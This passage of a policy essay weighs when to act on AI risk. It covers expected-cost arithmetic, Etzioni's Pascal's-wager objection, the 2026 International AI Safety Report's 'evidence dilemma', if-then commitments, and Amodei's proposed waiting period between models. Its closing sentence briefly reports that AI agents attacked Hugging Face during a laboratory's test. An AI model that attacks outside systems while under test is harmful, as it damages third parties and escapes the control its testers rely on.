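A more serious omission is that bad rules can last. Suppose an early law has one chance in ten of entrenching a mistaken rule that will cost society 60 units over its lifetime. That adds 6 units to the expected cost, for a total of 10.8, and even a 5% chance of danger no longer justifies the law. Research seldom carries this risk, because funders can drop a project that fails. But the officials who administer a law and the companies that have paid to comply with it may resist its repeal. Legislators can reduce the risk with an expiry date or a threshold that regulators may change, which applies Collingridge's remedy to the law itself.

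The same forecast can therefore support research now and legislation later. It can also support early legislation if the law is easy to undo.

### Pascal's wager

Etzioni raised a more basic objection in his 2020 article on warning signs. He wrote that theorists such as Bostrom want people to plan for very unlikely disasters as though they were inevitable, because the consequences would be so large. He compared this to Pascal's wager, in which even a slight chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to live as if God exists. Etzioni thought such reasoning could justify almost anything, since one can also imagine a god who punishes every Christian act.

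He is right about unlimited stakes. If the harm in the example were a million units instead of a thousand, the break-even chance would fall from 2.4% to about one in 40,000. If the harm were infinite, any chance above zero would be enough.

Kokotajlo replied that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon may be small but is much higher than the chance of a car accident today, and people still buckle their seat belts. At a 5% chance and with a finite harm, early work is justified in the same way as ordinary insurance. But suppose someone accepts Ng's estimate of a one in 10 million chance of human extinction over a century. Even if that whole chance fell within the five-year window, the harm would have to reach 240 million units to justify the same 8 units of work, and Etzioni's comparison would be fair.

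Safety work can add to the danger, so Etzioni's second god also has a real counterpart. Habryka thought that training on human feedback had done this by helping to start a race between companies. Counting only the disasters a measure might prevent would make nearly every measure look worthwhile, so the calculation should also include the disasters it might hasten.

### The same dispute in 2025 and 2026

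Governments now face this question with much shorter timelines. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was written by a group that included experts nominated by 30 countries. It recorded that some experts thought risks such as losing control of AI were decades away, while others thought AI could seriously endanger public safety within a few years.

Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve rapidly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but with less time between the stage when a technology's effects are hard to predict and the stage when the technology is hard to control. The report does not say which mistake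 governments should prefer, and it makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes on its page *International AI safety report 2026*.

Developers can ease the dilemma with "if-then" commitments, which tie safeguards to particular capabilities in advance. Anthropic made such a commitment in 2023. A press statement carried by the news agency AAP lists these commitments among the practical approaches in the 2026 report, but warns of "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps".

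A commitment like this divides the lead time into two stages. Developers design the test and the safeguards in advance, then impose the burdensome restrictions only if the test is positive. Only the second stage has to fit between the warning and the danger, so the commitment lets developers postpone restrictions but requires them to start the research early. It resembles the drill that Yudkowsky's reader proposed, as long as people can agree on what the test showed. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted early warnings to also give the public time for debate, which would make the second stage longer.

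In November 2026, two proposals differed on how much time there will be. One, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. In the model's terms, his waiting period would delay the danger, while most safety measures are meant to be ready before it comes.

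Sixty to ninety days may be enough to test a finished model, but it is short compared with an eight-year research programme. Anthropic had just delayed training its own next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company can't achieve much while its rivals continue, so a law that bound all the leading developers might gain considerably more time.

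In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the systems can do. They want institutional reform, and they call resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. Much of this work, such as fixing software flaws, would be useful whenever the danger arrived, so it is unlikely to be wasted and the case for starting it does not depend on a forecast.

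The two proposals rest on different dates. Slow adoption by organisations delays the deployment date, which matters most for jobs. Amodei's waiting period concerns the capability date, since a laboratory can use a new model to help develop the next one without needing customers to adopt it. The capability date is also the better guide for hacking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a laboratory's test, and no other organisation had to adopt them first.
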